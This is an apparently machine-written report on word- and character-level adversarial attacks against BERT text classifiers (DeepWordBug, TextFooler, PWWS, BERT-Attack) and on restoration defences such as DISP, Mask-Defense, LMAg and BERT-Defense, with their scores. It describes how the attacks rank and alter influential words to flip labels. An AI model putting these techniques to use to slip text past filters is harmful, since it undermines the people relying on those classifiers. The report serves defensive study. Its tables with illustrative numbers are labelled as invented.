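# Restoring perturbed words with masked language models, and what it costs on clean text

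## Attacked text, masked language models and how a defence is scored

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to a category, such as spam or ordinary mail, a favourable or unfavourable review, or one of four news topics. Neural networks do this well, but small changes to the wording can change their output even when a human reader would give the same answer. Spammers have long misspelled words to get past filters, and researchers have written programs that find such changes automatically.

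One family of defences, called restoration, tries to undo an attacker's changes before the classifier runs by replacing words in the input with a masked language model's predictions. A masked language model is a neural network trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. The best known is BERT, which researchers at Google published in 2018. Restoration's weakness is that it usually has to run on all incoming text, most of which nobody has attacked, and a replacement that helps the classifier on one review can cause an error on another.

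### Adversarial examples

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an altered text Xₐ that differs from the original X by a few inconspicuous changes, but to which the classifier F gives a different label, so that F(X) ≠ F(Xₐ). Its example is a one-line film review, "Old-form moviemaking at its best." Character-level attacks alter letters inside a word, such as adding a letter to turn "best" into "beast" or swapping two to turn it into "bets". A word-level attack replaces the whole word, in this case with "way", which is taken from the nearest neighbours of "best" in an embedding space, a table of numerical vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together.

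That last version shows a gap in the definition. "Old-form moviemaking at its way" no longer praises anything, so a classifier that stops labelling it positive has arguably made no mistake. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, therefore add the condition Sim(X, Xₐ) ≥ ε, which requires the similarity between the two texts to be at least a threshold ε. They also require that people still give the altered text its original label. Texts with letter edits tend to meet this second requirement. When Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, showed people 50 misspelled reviews that a classifier had got wrong, people's labels matched the original sentiment for 48 of them, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

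Attackers also differ in what they know. *BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) distinguishes four kinds: white-box attackers, who have access to the classifier's internals; those who can obtain only its probability scores; those who can obtain only its final decisions; and blind attackers, who know nothing about it. The four attacks that follow all need the scores. Each first ranks the words of a text by their influence on the output, then alters the influential ones until the label changes or it reaches a limit on edits.

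*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepWordBug, an attack that changes letters within words. One of its methods for ranking words replaces each word with an "unknown word" marker and measures how much the classifier's score changes. The attack then swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts letters in the top-ranked words, for example changing "heart" to "herat". With up to 30 edits per text, it cut one network's accuracy on AG's News, a set of news items in four topics, from 90.5% to about 25%.

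TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, ranks words by importance by deleting each one in turn. It then tries up to 50 near-synonyms from an embedding space, keeping only those that have the same part of speech and leave the sentence similar enough to the original. On IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, it cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing about 6% of the words.

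*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) presents PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and names with other names of the same type. For each word, PWWS picks the substitute that most lowers the probability of the true class. It orders the replacements by the size of that drop, weighted by the word's general influence. In one of the paper's examples, changing "funny" to "laughable" is enough to switch the classifier's label for a review from positive to negative.

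BERT-Attack masks words to rank them and draws replacements from BERT's most probable predictions. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) lowered the same IMDB accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words. This attack is difficult for the defences covered in this report because it inserts words to which a masked language model assigns high probability in context.

### Masked language modelling

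BERT processes text as word-pieces, units from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words are single pieces, while rarer ones fall into several: "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less", where the hash marks show that the piece continues a word. In training, as Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe it, a random 15% of the positions in each text become prediction targets. For every target position i the network computes a score s(w) for each piece w in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

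P(w | surrounding words) = exp s(w) / Σᵥ exp s(v)

The sum runs over all pieces v in the vocabulary. The training loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ log P(xᵢ | surrounding words), summed over the target positions. It falls as the model gives more probability to the original piece xᵢ at each position. The training text needs no human labels because the original pieces serve as the answers.

BERT's training replaces each target word with a mask token 80% of the time and with a random word 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the remaining 10%. If the target is "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", a random replacement might give "my dog is apple". Devlin and colleagues chose this mixture because the mask token never occurs when BERT is later used as a classifier, and training on masks alone would widen this mismatch between training and use.

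The mixture also matters for restoration because it trains BERT to predict the right word at some positions where a wrong one is visible. A defence can therefore either mask a suspicious word or leave it in place and have BERT predict the word anyway. But in training the wrong words appeared at only 1.5% of positions and were chosen at random, and a random word is not much like a carefully chosen near-synonym or a typo.

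The words around a mask often don't determine the hidden word. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates masking with "this movie is great". With "great" hidden, the other three words don't favour it over "dreadful", yet a sentiment classifier depends on that word. Li and colleagues make the same point with "I like the cat", where "dog" would be just as fluent, and they note that BERT's predictions do not separate synonyms from antonyms. Their attack starts from the true word, so it can use a dictionary to filter out antonyms. A defence that fills in a masked word has no true word to look up, which is one reason restoration can reduce accuracy on clean text.

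Typos cause a different problem. Pruthi and colleagues show a review calling a film "relentless and beautiful" whose predicted sentiment changes from positive to negative when "beautiful" becomes "beuatiful". The misspelled word might, for example, split into "be", "##ua", "##ti" and "##ful" (the real split depends on the vocabulary), which have little in common with the single piece "beautiful". *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) summarises work by Benamar and colleagues, who measured the effect in two French versions of BERT. They paired 100 misspelled words from each of three domains with the correct forms and compared the resulting tokens. Average cosine similarity, which is 100% for vectors pointing the same way, was 39% for medical text, 27% for emails and 19% for legal text.

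Pruthi and colleagues found that using word-pieces makes a classifier more vulnerable to misspellings, even though part of the word survives. A classifier with a fixed list of whole words turns nearly every misspelling into the same "unknown" token, whereas one that uses word-pieces receives a different input for each misspelling, so an attacker can try them until one works. With one adversarially chosen letter edit per sentence, the accuracy of their BERT classifier fell from 90.3% to 45.8%, lower than that of a whole-word network, which fell from 79.2% to 58.6%. The fragments of a misspelled word also make restoration harder, because they are part of the context from which the model must predict the neighbouring words.

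### Restoring first, classifying second

The defended system runs a restoration step R before the classifier F, so it computes F(R(x)) instead of F(x). R replaces some words in the incoming text x and outputs ordinary text, so F can often stay unchanged, as it does in the work of Zhou and colleagues. One restorer can then serve several classifiers, and it can learn from unlabelled text. Some systems give up part of this convenience by training the restorer and classifier together. One example is *RMLM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which defends against synonym attacks.

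Adversarial training is the main alternative. It adds attacked texts with their correct labels to the training data, which changes F and leaves the input alone. It requires retraining and may not protect against attacks that the training data lacked. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, it raised BERT's accuracy under the one-letter attack only from 45.8% to 47.0%, because the model did not generalise to attacks on new words. Gao and colleagues had more success against DeepWordBug, raising accuracy on attacked texts from around 12% to 62%. The method's value therefore depends a good deal on the attack and the classifier.

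Spelling correction is the direct predecessor of restoration. Sperduti and Moreo class it among "double step" methods, which correct the text first and then do the task. In a test by Gao and colleagues on a four-class task, swapping letters cut accuracy from 88.5% to 14.8%, and an off-the-shelf autocorrector brought it back to 77.3%. When the attack deleted two letters from each chosen word, accuracy with the autocorrector was only 33.7%, not far above guessing.

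Pruthi and colleagues replaced the autocorrector with a trained word recogniser, a recurrent network that predicts each word from its first letter, its last letter, an unordered bag of the letters between, and the neighbouring words. It raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 75.0%. That result came from a version that replaced unfamiliar words with the neutral word "a" and got 10.6% of words wrong. A version that passed unfamiliar words to a second, broader recogniser got only 6.9% wrong, but BERT's accuracy under attack was lower, at 73.0%. The simpler rule leaves an attacker fewer distinct outputs to choose from. Good word recovery is therefore weak evidence of a good defence unless the classifier's accuracy is also measured.

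Spelling correction fails when an attack leaves no spelling mistake. A corrector that checks words one at a time would let through "laughable", "beast" and "bets", because all three are correctly spelled. It also fails on heavier distortions. Keller and colleagues tested ten kinds of letter-level attack, including dropped vowels ("A mn is drvng a cr") and phonetic respelling, and found that both a standard spellchecker and the recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues performed poorly. Masked language models can add what a dictionary lacks, an estimate of which words fit the sentence.

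### The scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a system classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still classifies correctly after the attacker has tried to change the output. Inputs misclassified before the attack also count as wrong. The drop in clean accuracy from a defence is the clean accuracy without it minus the clean accuracy with it, in percentage points.

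Attack success rate is the share of initially correct inputs that the attacker manages to turn wrong:

attack success rate = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy

Wang and colleagues describe the attack success rate as a share of all test samples, but their numbers fit the formula above. For an undefended classifier on AG's News, they report 94.4% clean accuracy, 45.1% accuracy under PWWS and a success rate of 52.0%, whereas dividing by all samples would give about 49%. The measure is still widely used, and *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) includes it among five criteria for comparing attacks. It can mislead when reported alone. If two defences both end at 40% accuracy under attack, the attack success rate is 50% against the one with 80% clean accuracy and 56% against the one with 90%, so the defence that is worse on clean text looks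 safer.

A defence's score depends as much on how the attacker produced the texts as on the formula. Static evaluation reuses attacks made against the undefended classifier. Zhou and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each test text, kept one that changed the classifier's prediction if any did, and then ran their defence on the resulting set. In dynamic evaluation, the attacker queries the defended system and keeps searching until its output changes, as in the tests of Wang and colleagues. The dynamic test is normally harder, and an attack designed around the particular defence can be harder still.

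In an invented example, an undefended classifier gets 920 of 1,000 film reviews right. An attacker makes it misclassify 736 of those, leaving 184 correct. With restoration switched on, the system gets 900 of the unattacked reviews right. Of those 900, 630 stay correct when the system is given the texts from the first attack, but only 405 do when the attacker starts again and queries the defended system.

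| | Undefended | Defended, static | Defended, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 18.4% | 63.0% | 40.5% |
| Attack success rate | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Clean cost | – | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

This defence loses 2.0 points of accuracy on clean texts and, by the dynamic figures, gains 22.1 points on attacked ones. It therefore raises overall accuracy only if more than 2.0 / (2.0 + 22.1), or about 8%, of inputs are attacks. By the static figures, the break-even point is about 4%.

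## Flagging suspicious words and filling them from context

The fewer words a restoration step replaces, the less it can damage clean text. A defence can limit replacements by first looking for suspicious words and leaving all the others alone. It can then miss an altered word or replace it with the wrong one. Experiments on an early system called DISP make it possible to measure the loss from each error separately.

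### How DISP works

Zhou and colleagues built DISP ("learning to discriminate perturbations") from two BERT models. One finds altered words and the other estimates the original words.

The model that finds altered words, called the discriminator, computes a vector Tᵢ of 768 numbers for each token i, a token being a word or word-piece. The vector depends on the token and on its context. DISP computes two scores from it, one for "altered" (c = 1) and one for "unaltered" (c = 0):

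score_c(i) = w_c · Tᵢ + b_c

It flags the token if the score for "altered" is higher. To learn the weights w_c and b_c, Zhou and colleagues attacked their own training texts, drawing a new random sample of letter-level and word-level changes on each pass through the data. They knew which tokens they had changed, so they didn't need hand-made labels. The training attacks came from the same two families as the test attacks, which favours DISP in the results below.

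For each flagged token, DISP then takes four steps:

1. It cuts out a window of five tokens with the flagged one in the middle, and puts a mask in the middle position.
2. The other BERT model, the embedding estimator, reads only this window. It computes a vector at the masked position, and a matrix converts that vector into an estimated embedding e of 300 numbers.
3. DISP searches a table of word embeddings for the word whose embedding lies closest to e.
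4. It puts that word in place of the flagged token.

DISP searches the table for the word nearest e by linking each embedding to some of its neighbours in a graph and following the links towards e. This usually finds the nearest word or one almost as near, and takes time proportional to log n, where n is the size of the table. Comparing e with every entry would take time proportional to n.

BERT can already predict words, but DISP first estimates an embedding. Zhou and colleagues argue that predicting exact words takes large and varied training data, that a model trained on a small collection may overfit, and that a word of similar meaning should be enough for the classifier. In one of their examples, DISP replaces the misspelled "orignal" in "a very orignal artist" with "imaginative", and the review stays positive. In *BERT Defender*, the published code for DISP, the GitHub user joey1993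 adds that the estimator avoids "a huge softmax", which would calculate a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

The estimator learns by sliding the five-token window over training texts, masking the middle word each time and minimising the squared distance between e and that word's true embedding v(w). This choice of loss has a consequence. For a given context, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average embedding of all the words that could stand there, weighted by their probabilities:

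e* = Σ P(w | context) v(w)

If "great" and "dreadful" fit a gap equally well, the best estimate lies halfway between them, and the nearest word may be a neutral one. A neutral word can be useful because the decision then depends on the rest of the review, but it doesn't help if the rest contains no other clue.

### How many words DISP finds, and how many it flags by mistake

Zhou and colleagues tested DISP on IMDb reviews, which average 262 words, and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that average 19 words. The tests were all static and used five kinds of change: inserting a letter, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, replacing a word with a random one, and replacing a word with one of its ten nearest neighbours in an embedding space.

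Recall is the share of altered words that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that fall on altered words. On SST-2, DISP had an average recall of 77% and precision of 83%, against 60% and 36% for a spelling corrector. On IMDb, DISP's recall fell to 42% and its precision to 67%. The corrector's recall was still 59% there, but its precision was only 2.7%.

These figures give the number of false flags per attacked text. Suppose each text contains one altered word. The number of correct flags per text then equals the recall. Since precision is correct flags divided by all flags,

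false flags per text = recall × (1/precision − 1)

For IMDb, this gives 0.4179 × (1/0.6690 − 1) ≈ 0.2 for DISP and 0.5891 × (1/0.0270 − 1) ≈ 21 for the spelling corrector.

The calculation depends on the assumption of one altered word. The notes by joey1993 support it, since they describe a test set in which the attack changed a single word in each text. The corrector's results offer another check. A spelling corrector that looks at words one at a time should make the same number of false flags whatever the attacker did to some other word, and the formula gives almost the same number for all five attacks:

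| Change to one word (IMDb) | Corrector: recall | Corrector: false flags per text | DISP: recall | DISP: false flags per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter inserted | 93.7% | 20.9 | 50.7% | 0.05 |
| Letter deleted | 80.5% | 21.0 | 48.9% | 0.11 |
| Letters swapped | 89.0% | 21.0 | 50.0% | 0.06 |
| Random word | 17.9% | 21.1 | 38.8% | 0.35 |
| Near neighbour | 13.5% | 21.0 | 20.6% | 0.81 |

This check shows only that every attack altered the same number of words, but together with the code notes it makes the assumption fairly safe. Averaging the last column gives 0.28 false flags per text for DISP instead of 0.2, because the overall precision and recall are averages over very different attacks. With either figure, DISP wrongly flags fewer than one word in 900, while the corrector wrongly flags about one in 12.

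DISP falsely flags words in one in twenty reviews when the attacker inserts a letter, and in four in five when the attacker replaces a word with a near neighbour. This may be because DISP judges words by their context, so a well-formed but odd word can make the words beside it look wrong too.

### Missed words and wrong fills

On SST-2, the undefended BERT classifier got 92.3% of unattacked sentences right. Changing one word cut this to 63.5% on average, and DISP brought it back to 80.8%. To find the source of the remaining 11.5-point loss, Zhou and colleagues still let the discriminator choose which words to replace but filled in the true words instead of the estimator's, which raised accuracy to 84.3%.

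When each flagged word is replaced with the true word, a false flag does no harm because the word stays the same. The remaining accuracy loss of 8.0 points (92.3 − 84.3) must therefore come from altered words that DISP failed to flag. The other 3.5 points are lost to wrong fills, including fills where nothing needed replacing.

| Change to one word (SST-2) | Undefended | Spelling corrector | DISP | DISP with true words | Points lost to missed words | Points lost to wrong fills |
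|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter inserted | 65.0% | 90.8% | 82.8% | 87.7% | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Letter deleted | 65.4% | 81.9% | 82.8% | 86.8% | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Letters swapped | 67.7% | 88.4% | 83.0% | 88.0% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Random word | 53.9% | 59.9% | 77.7% | 79.7% | 12.6 | 2.0 |
| Near neighbour | 65.6% | 70.0% | 77.8% | 79.2% | 13.1 | 1.4 |
| Mean | 63.5% | 78.2% | 80.8% | 84.3% | 8.0 | 3.5 |

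The averages don't show that the cause of the remaining loss depends on the type of attack. When the attacker substitutes whole words, nearly all the loss comes from failing to find them, and a better fill would gain less than about two points. When the attacker edits letters, wrong fills cause about as much loss as missed words. The spelling corrector does well on these letter edits, beating DISP by 8 points on inserted letters and 5 on swapped ones.

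Two failures in Zhou and colleagues' paper show why. The sentence "My reaction in a word: disapponitment" is negative, but DISP replaces the misspelled word with "that" and the classifier labels the result positive. The five-token window holds little more than "word:" and a full stop, which fit thousands of words. The letters of "disapponitment" would have identified the word, but DISP discards them when it masks the position. In "a painfulily funtny ode to gbad behavior", a positive description, DISP correctly restores "painfully" but turns "funtny" into "silly" and "gbad" into "one", and the classifier switches to negative. "Silly" is close to "funny" in an embedding space because the two words occur in similar sentences, but it is much less complimentary. The window around "funtny" also included the misspelled "painfulily", so DISP was filling the gap from partly corrupted context.

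Running the spelling corrector before DISP raised average accuracy on attacked SST-2 sentences from 80.8% to 85.0%. On IMDb, the same combination lowered it from 93.1% to 90.9%, which is consistent with the corrector needlessly flagging 21 words per review.

In much larger models, too, finding a damaged word is easier than recovering it. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model, on school mathematics problems with typing errors in 10% of the words. On 100 problems, the errors reduced its accuracy from 80% to 42%. Replacing the embeddings of the damaged tokens with those of nearby undamaged ones, which is similar to DISP's lookup, raised accuracy only to 52%. Another defence, which works on the tokens, reliably detected broken-up words but could not recover the originals.

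### DISP on longer reviews, clean text and other attacks

The IMDb accuracies look better than the SST-2 ones and are harder to explain. One changed word in a long review cut accuracy only from 94.3% to 85.7% on average, and DISP brought it back to 93.1% even though it found only 42% of the altered words. With near neighbours, accuracy rose from 86.2% to 93.5% while DISP found 21% of the altered words. If DISP had found harmful and harmless changes equally often and perfectly repaired those it found, accuracy in the near-neighbour case would have reached only about 88%. The same calculation for SST-2 gives 80.3%, close to the 79.2% that Zhou and colleagues measured with the true words filled in.

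So on IMDb, either DISP finds the changes that matter far more often than other changes, or its replacements of other words also undo attacks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the better recovery to the richer context of long reviews, but the estimator reads only five tokens regardless of review length. Extra context can help the discriminator or the classifier, but it can't help the estimator choose a replacement word. The high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that DISP recovers words well in long texts.

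On unattacked text, DISP left SST-2 accuracy unchanged at 92.3% and lowered IMDb accuracy from 94.3% to 93.8%. The spelling corrector lowered accuracy by 0.6 points on SST-2 and 2.4 on IMDb, and adversarial training with new attacked examples in every pass lowered it by 0.5 and 4.3. DISP's advantage here probably comes mostly from its small number of false flags. Whether even a half-point loss is acceptable depends on the share of inputs that are attacks.

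DISP also transferred from one collection of film reviews to another. With a discriminator and estimator trained on IMDb, it reached 80.0% accuracy on attacked SST-2 sentences, compared with 80.8% when both were trained on SST-2. Zhou and colleagues also tested DISP on judging whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable. Altering one word per sentence cut BERT's accuracy from 85.2% to 12.1%, and DISP raised it to 55.0%. Many of these alterations must have made the sentence unacceptable, so the result measures how often DISP recovers the original sentence's label more than how often it corrects a mistaken classifier. The test does not include DISP's accuracy on unattacked sentences, which matters here because a restorer that repairs bad grammar removes the errors this classifier has to detect.

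DISP's results were less favourable in an independent test by Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020). *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* tested it against synonym attacks on RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT. On IMDb, the PWWS attack cut RoBERTa's accuracy from 93.4% to 41.0%, and DISP raised it to 68.7%, regaining about half of the loss. On SST-2, PWWS cut accuracy from 94.9% to 57.4%, and DISP raised it to 71.0%, regaining about a third. When the attacker swapped in random synonyms, which did little damage, DISP lowered SST-2 accuracy slightly, from 87.2% to 86.6%. It also marked 9.4% of unaltered IMDb reviews and 11.9% of unaltered SST-2 sentences as attacked.

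One of their examples contains every kind of error. The original is "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". PWWS changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous". DISP replaced "impertinent" with "little", missed "odoriferous", and changed the unperturbed "a" to "the". RoBERTa still returned to the correct label, positive, with 79.3% confidence, because removing one of the two substituted words was enough.

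Mozes and colleagues noticed that synonym attacks tend to insert rare words, so they built a simple defence that replaces each word below a frequency threshold with the most frequent of its synonyms and embedding neighbours. Without a masked language model, it raised accuracy under PWWS to 75.4% on IMDb and 78.2% on SST-2, ahead of DISP on both. Applying the same rule to unattacked text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2. As Mozes and colleagues point out, the rule covers only word substitutions, while DISP also handles altered letters. But on synonym attacks, a BERT-based detector should do better than this rule.

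### Choosing improbable words: Mask-Defense

DISP's discriminator must be trained on attacked texts. The probability that an ordinary masked language model gives to the word actually in the text could replace that discriminator. McDermott, Yang and Mao (2023), in *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation*, use this probability in Mask-Defense, which needs no training and no access to the classifier's output.

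Mask-Defense masks each word in turn and computes its loss:

Lᵢ = −log P(wᵢ | the other words)

It then goes through the words in descending order of loss. For each word, it checks BERT's 50 most probable predictions in order and accepts the first that is similar enough to the current word. If none qualifies, or if BERT predicts the word already there, the word stays. The procedure stops after n replacements, and McDermott and colleagues set n to 3.

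The similarity test deals with BERT's habit of offering "good" and "bad" for the same gap. It uses embeddings designed to place synonyms close together, and accepts a candidate only if

C(old word, new word) ≥ μ + ασ

Here C is cosine similarity, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over all pairs of words in the table, and α is 2. Unlike DISP, Mask-Defense still uses the suspicious word after masking it. This suits synonym attacks, since a near-synonym of the original word helps identify it. It does not suit misspellings, because Mask-Defense can only replace words that are in the embedding table, and most misspelled words are not.

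TextFooler altered a news item about the Irish football team, including changing "manager" to "governance" and "win" to "getting", and the classifier changed its label from sports to world news. Mask-Defense restored "manager" and replaced "getting" with "victory" and "ha" with "were". Several other alterations remained, but the classifier labeled the item as sports again.

McDermott and colleagues collected 1,000 successful attacks for each of two attack methods, TextFooler and PWWS, on two datasets, AG's News and Yelp, a set of customer reviews labelled positive or negative. Mask-Defense restored the right label for 79.0% of the TextFooler attacks on AG's News and 75.6% on Yelp, and for 68.8% and 65.7% of the PWWS attacks. These percentages are shares of successful attacks, not accuracies under attack. TextFooler left 19.8% of all AG's News texts correctly classified and flipped 74.6%.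 Restoring 79.0% of the flipped texts would bring accuracy to about 78%, if Mask-Defense rarely causes errors on the texts where the attack failed.

On unattacked texts, the defence preserved 98.2% of the classifier's correct predictions on AG's News and 98.7% on Yelp. The test left out texts that the classifier had got wrong, so it could not count any that the defence happened to correct. Since the classifier's accuracy was about 95% on AG's News and 97% on Yelp, the defence lowers accuracy on clean text by at most 1.7 points and 1.3 points, respectively.

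Three replacements worked about as well on Yelp reviews, which average 179 words, as on AG's News items, which average 53. McDermott and colleagues infer that replacing a few high-loss words is enough to reverse an attack regardless of text length. Another possible reason is that TextFooler and PWWS stop as soon as the label changes, so most of the texts they produce lie just across the classifier's decision boundary, where a small change in almost any direction might bring them back.

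The failures support this reading. For TextFooler on AG's News, the classifier's average loss on attacked texts was 1.28 (a probability of roughly 28% for the true class) where Mask-Defense later succeeded and 2.24 (roughly 11%) where it failed. The defence works best when the attack has barely succeeded. McDermott and colleagues compared it only with no defence. A comparison with a version that replaced three random words would have shown how much the choice of words contributes.

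A correct word can also get a high loss if the context doesn't narrow down the choice. In "I saw a big [mask]", many nouns would fit, so whichever noun the writer chose gets a high loss. In clean text, this is often why a word has a high loss, and the similarity test then has to keep its replacement harmless.

### Choosing influential words: LMAg

An attacker changes the words that most affect the classifier, so a defender can look for the same words. Xu, Berti-Equille and colleagues (2022), in *In Situ Augmentation for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, do this with LMAg, which reads the classifier's gradients. A gradient measures how quickly an output changes when an input moves slightly. If p is the probability of the class that the classifier currently predicts and eᵢ is the embedding of word-piece i, the weight of that piece is the length of the gradient:

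wᵢ = ‖∂ log p / ∂eᵢ‖

If all the pieces with the highest weights were masked, BERT could reverse the sentiment of a film review, because those pieces are likely to be the adjectives that express the verdict. LMAg therefore draws the positions to mask at random, giving piece i a probability proportional to wᵢ^α on each draw. With α = 0, every piece has the same chance. Xu and colleagues use α = 0.6, so a piece with ten times the weight of another is about four times as likely to be drawn.

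The number of draws is 20% of the text's length. LMAg masks the chosen positions and takes BERT's most probable word at every position in the text, so unmasked words can change too. It makes ten such versions, classifies each one, and returns the majority label. The classifier needs no retraining, but Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict words in each dataset's training texts.

In one printed example, a negative review calls a film "dreary and sluggish". TextFooler changed this to "sorrowful and unmotivated" and "the update" to "the refreshing", and the classifier then labeled the review positive. Of five printed versions from LMAg, the classifier labeled four negative. Most of them still contained "sorrowful and unmotivated", but "refreshing" had become "film". The classifier labeled the fifth positive, an error of the kind that the vote can correct.

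Xu and colleagues tested LMAg on five datasets with five attacks, including PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. In the static test, LMAg raised accuracy under attack by 51.5 points on average, slightly less than the 53.7 points from adversarial training. When the attacker could query the defended system, LMAg's gain fell by about two thirds to 17.3 points, which was still more than the 6.6 points from adversarial training.

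On clean text Xu and colleagues describe a slight loss of accuracy with the standard settings. Their experiments with other settings are more informative:

- With one version instead of ten, clean accuracy fell by as much as 6 points on SST-2. They suggest that when 20% of the words are hidden, BERT may write a sentence whose true label is different. Going from one version to ten removed much of the loss.
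- Masking more words raised accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy.
- A larger α did the same, because the same few influential words then went missing in one version after another, and the vote had less variety to draw on.

The vote takes extra computing time. LMAg needs a forward and a backward pass to obtain the gradients, ten passes for BERT to fill the masks, and ten more to classify the results, for a total of 22 passes instead of one. Running them in parallel on a GPU reduced the slowdown to 4.4 times.

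### What each selector picks in clean text

According to *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), gradients are risky on clean text because the largest ones fall on the words that carry the meaning, whereas in an attacked text they tend to fall on the attacker's words. The paper reports this effect in GradMask, a defence that masks the words with the highest gradients and checks how much the classifier's confidence changes. As GradMask masked more words per text, it treated more clean texts as attacks. The problem is less serious for *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which uses gradients only to skip unimportant words and uses a masked language model to detect attacks.

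RTD-Guard finds suspicious words with the discriminator from ELECTRA. In ELECTRA's pretraining, a small masked language model fills masked positions in ordinary text with plausible guesses, and the discriminator classifies each word as original or replaced. DISP's discriminator performs nearly the same task, but ELECTRA's is trained without attacks, and RTD-Guard uses the published model without further tuning. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious words and uses the change in the classifier's confidence to accept or reject the whole input, without restoring the original words.

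The words RTD-Guard flags still matter for restoration. Zhu and colleagues report that the words ELECTRA rates least natural in clean sentences are mostly proper nouns, rare names and connecting words. Losing one seldom changes the sentiment of a review. It could matter more for news topics, where a name may decide the category, yet RTD-Guard separated attacked from clean texts about as well on AG's News as on two sets of reviews.

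They also tried filling the five positions with ELECTRA's predictions instead of leaving them masked, and detection hardly changed. All their attacks replaced whole words. On attacks of this kind, DISP lost 13 points by failing to flag altered words and less than 2 by filling them incorrectly, so improving how the altered words are found would help more than improving how they are filled.

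## Combining spelling evidence with context

DISP failed on "disapponitment" because it did not use the word's spelling. Swapping two neighbouring letters gives "disappointment", and no other English word is close. Attackers want people to be able to read the misspelled words, so they usually keep most of the letters. Spelling is therefore often a better guide to the original word than context is.

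Letters alone aren't always enough either. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (2022) gives the example "actuall", which could be "actual" with an extra letter or "actually" with one missing. "Acress" is one edit from "actress", "acres" and "across". *Context-sensitive Spelling Correction Using Google Web 1T 5-Gram Information* (2012) cites a 1990 experiment by Kernighan, Church and Gale in which a corrector chose "acres" although the writer had meant "actress". According to *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery*, the three people who judged that program's corrections were much happier when they could see a line or two of surrounding text, and the program's developers later added the neighbouring words to its calculation.

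### Multiplying the two probabilities

Let s be a word as it appears in the text, w a candidate for the true word, and c the rest of the text. BERT-Defense, the system of Keller and colleagues, scores each candidate by a product:

P(w | s, c) ∝ P(w | s) × P(w | c)

The first factor comes from the spelling and the second from BERT. Keller and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that the attacker alters each word independently of the others. Bayes' theorem shows what else the rule needs. It gives

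P(w | s, c) ∝ P(s | w, c) × P(w | c)

If the context has no influence on how a given word gets misspelled, P(s | w, c) equals P(s | w), which is proportional to P(w | s) / P(w). The posterior is then

P(w | s, c) ∝ P(w | s) × P(w | c) / P(w)

BERT-Defense leaves out the division by P(w), the word's overall frequency. This does no harm if the spelling factor treats all words as equally common, and in BERT-Defense it does, because it depends only on the edit distance d, the number of letter changes between two words:

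P(w | s) = exp(−d(s, w)) / Σᵥ exp(−d(s, v))

So dividing each candidate's product by the sum over all candidates gives a proper posterior. A spelling model that also favoured common words would count word frequency twice, because BERT's predictions already reflect it.

In practice the rule is only approximately Bayesian. The formula for P(w | s) makes each extra edit 2.7 times less likely, regardless of the letters involved or the length of the word. *A Simple yet Effective Training-free Prompt-free Approach to Chinese Spelling Correction* (2024) instead sorts pairs of characters into five types, including similar pronunciation and similar shape, and uses each type's frequency in a small sample of errors as its probability. Keller and colleagues also use a softmax temperature of 0.25 for BERT and 1 for the spelling, which raises BERT's probabilities to a power and so changes how much the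 context counts.

The independence assumption is reasonable for random typos, but less so when an attacker ranks words by their influence on the classifier, because the chance that a given word is altered then depends on the sentence it appears in.

The example below uses three candidates each for "funtny", which DISP changed to "silly", and for "vapid" in the clean phrase "an hour of vapid dialogue". The context probabilities are invented, cover only each word's three candidates, and are multiplied in without temperature adjustment.

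| Word in the text | Candidate | Edits | P(w \| spelling) | P(w \| context) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| funtny | funny | 1 | 72.1% | 30% | 0.216 | 90.8% |
| funtny | funky | 2 | 26.5% | 5% | 0.013 | 5.6% |
| funtny | silly | 5 | 1.3% | 65% | 0.009 | 3.6% |
| vapid | vapid | 0 | 66.5% | 10% | 0.067 | 23.8% |
| vapid | rapid | 1 | 24.5% | 85% | 0.208 | 74.5% |
| vapid | rabid | 2 | 9.0% | 5% | 0.005 | 1.6% |

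Combining spelling evidence with context recovers the right word for "funtny", where context alone would favour a different one. But it also replaces "vapid", which is spelled correctly, and the review loses its criticism. A correct word is replaced whenever the masked language model gives a word one edit away more than e (about 2.7) times the probability of the original. The model will often favour a common word over a rare one by that much.

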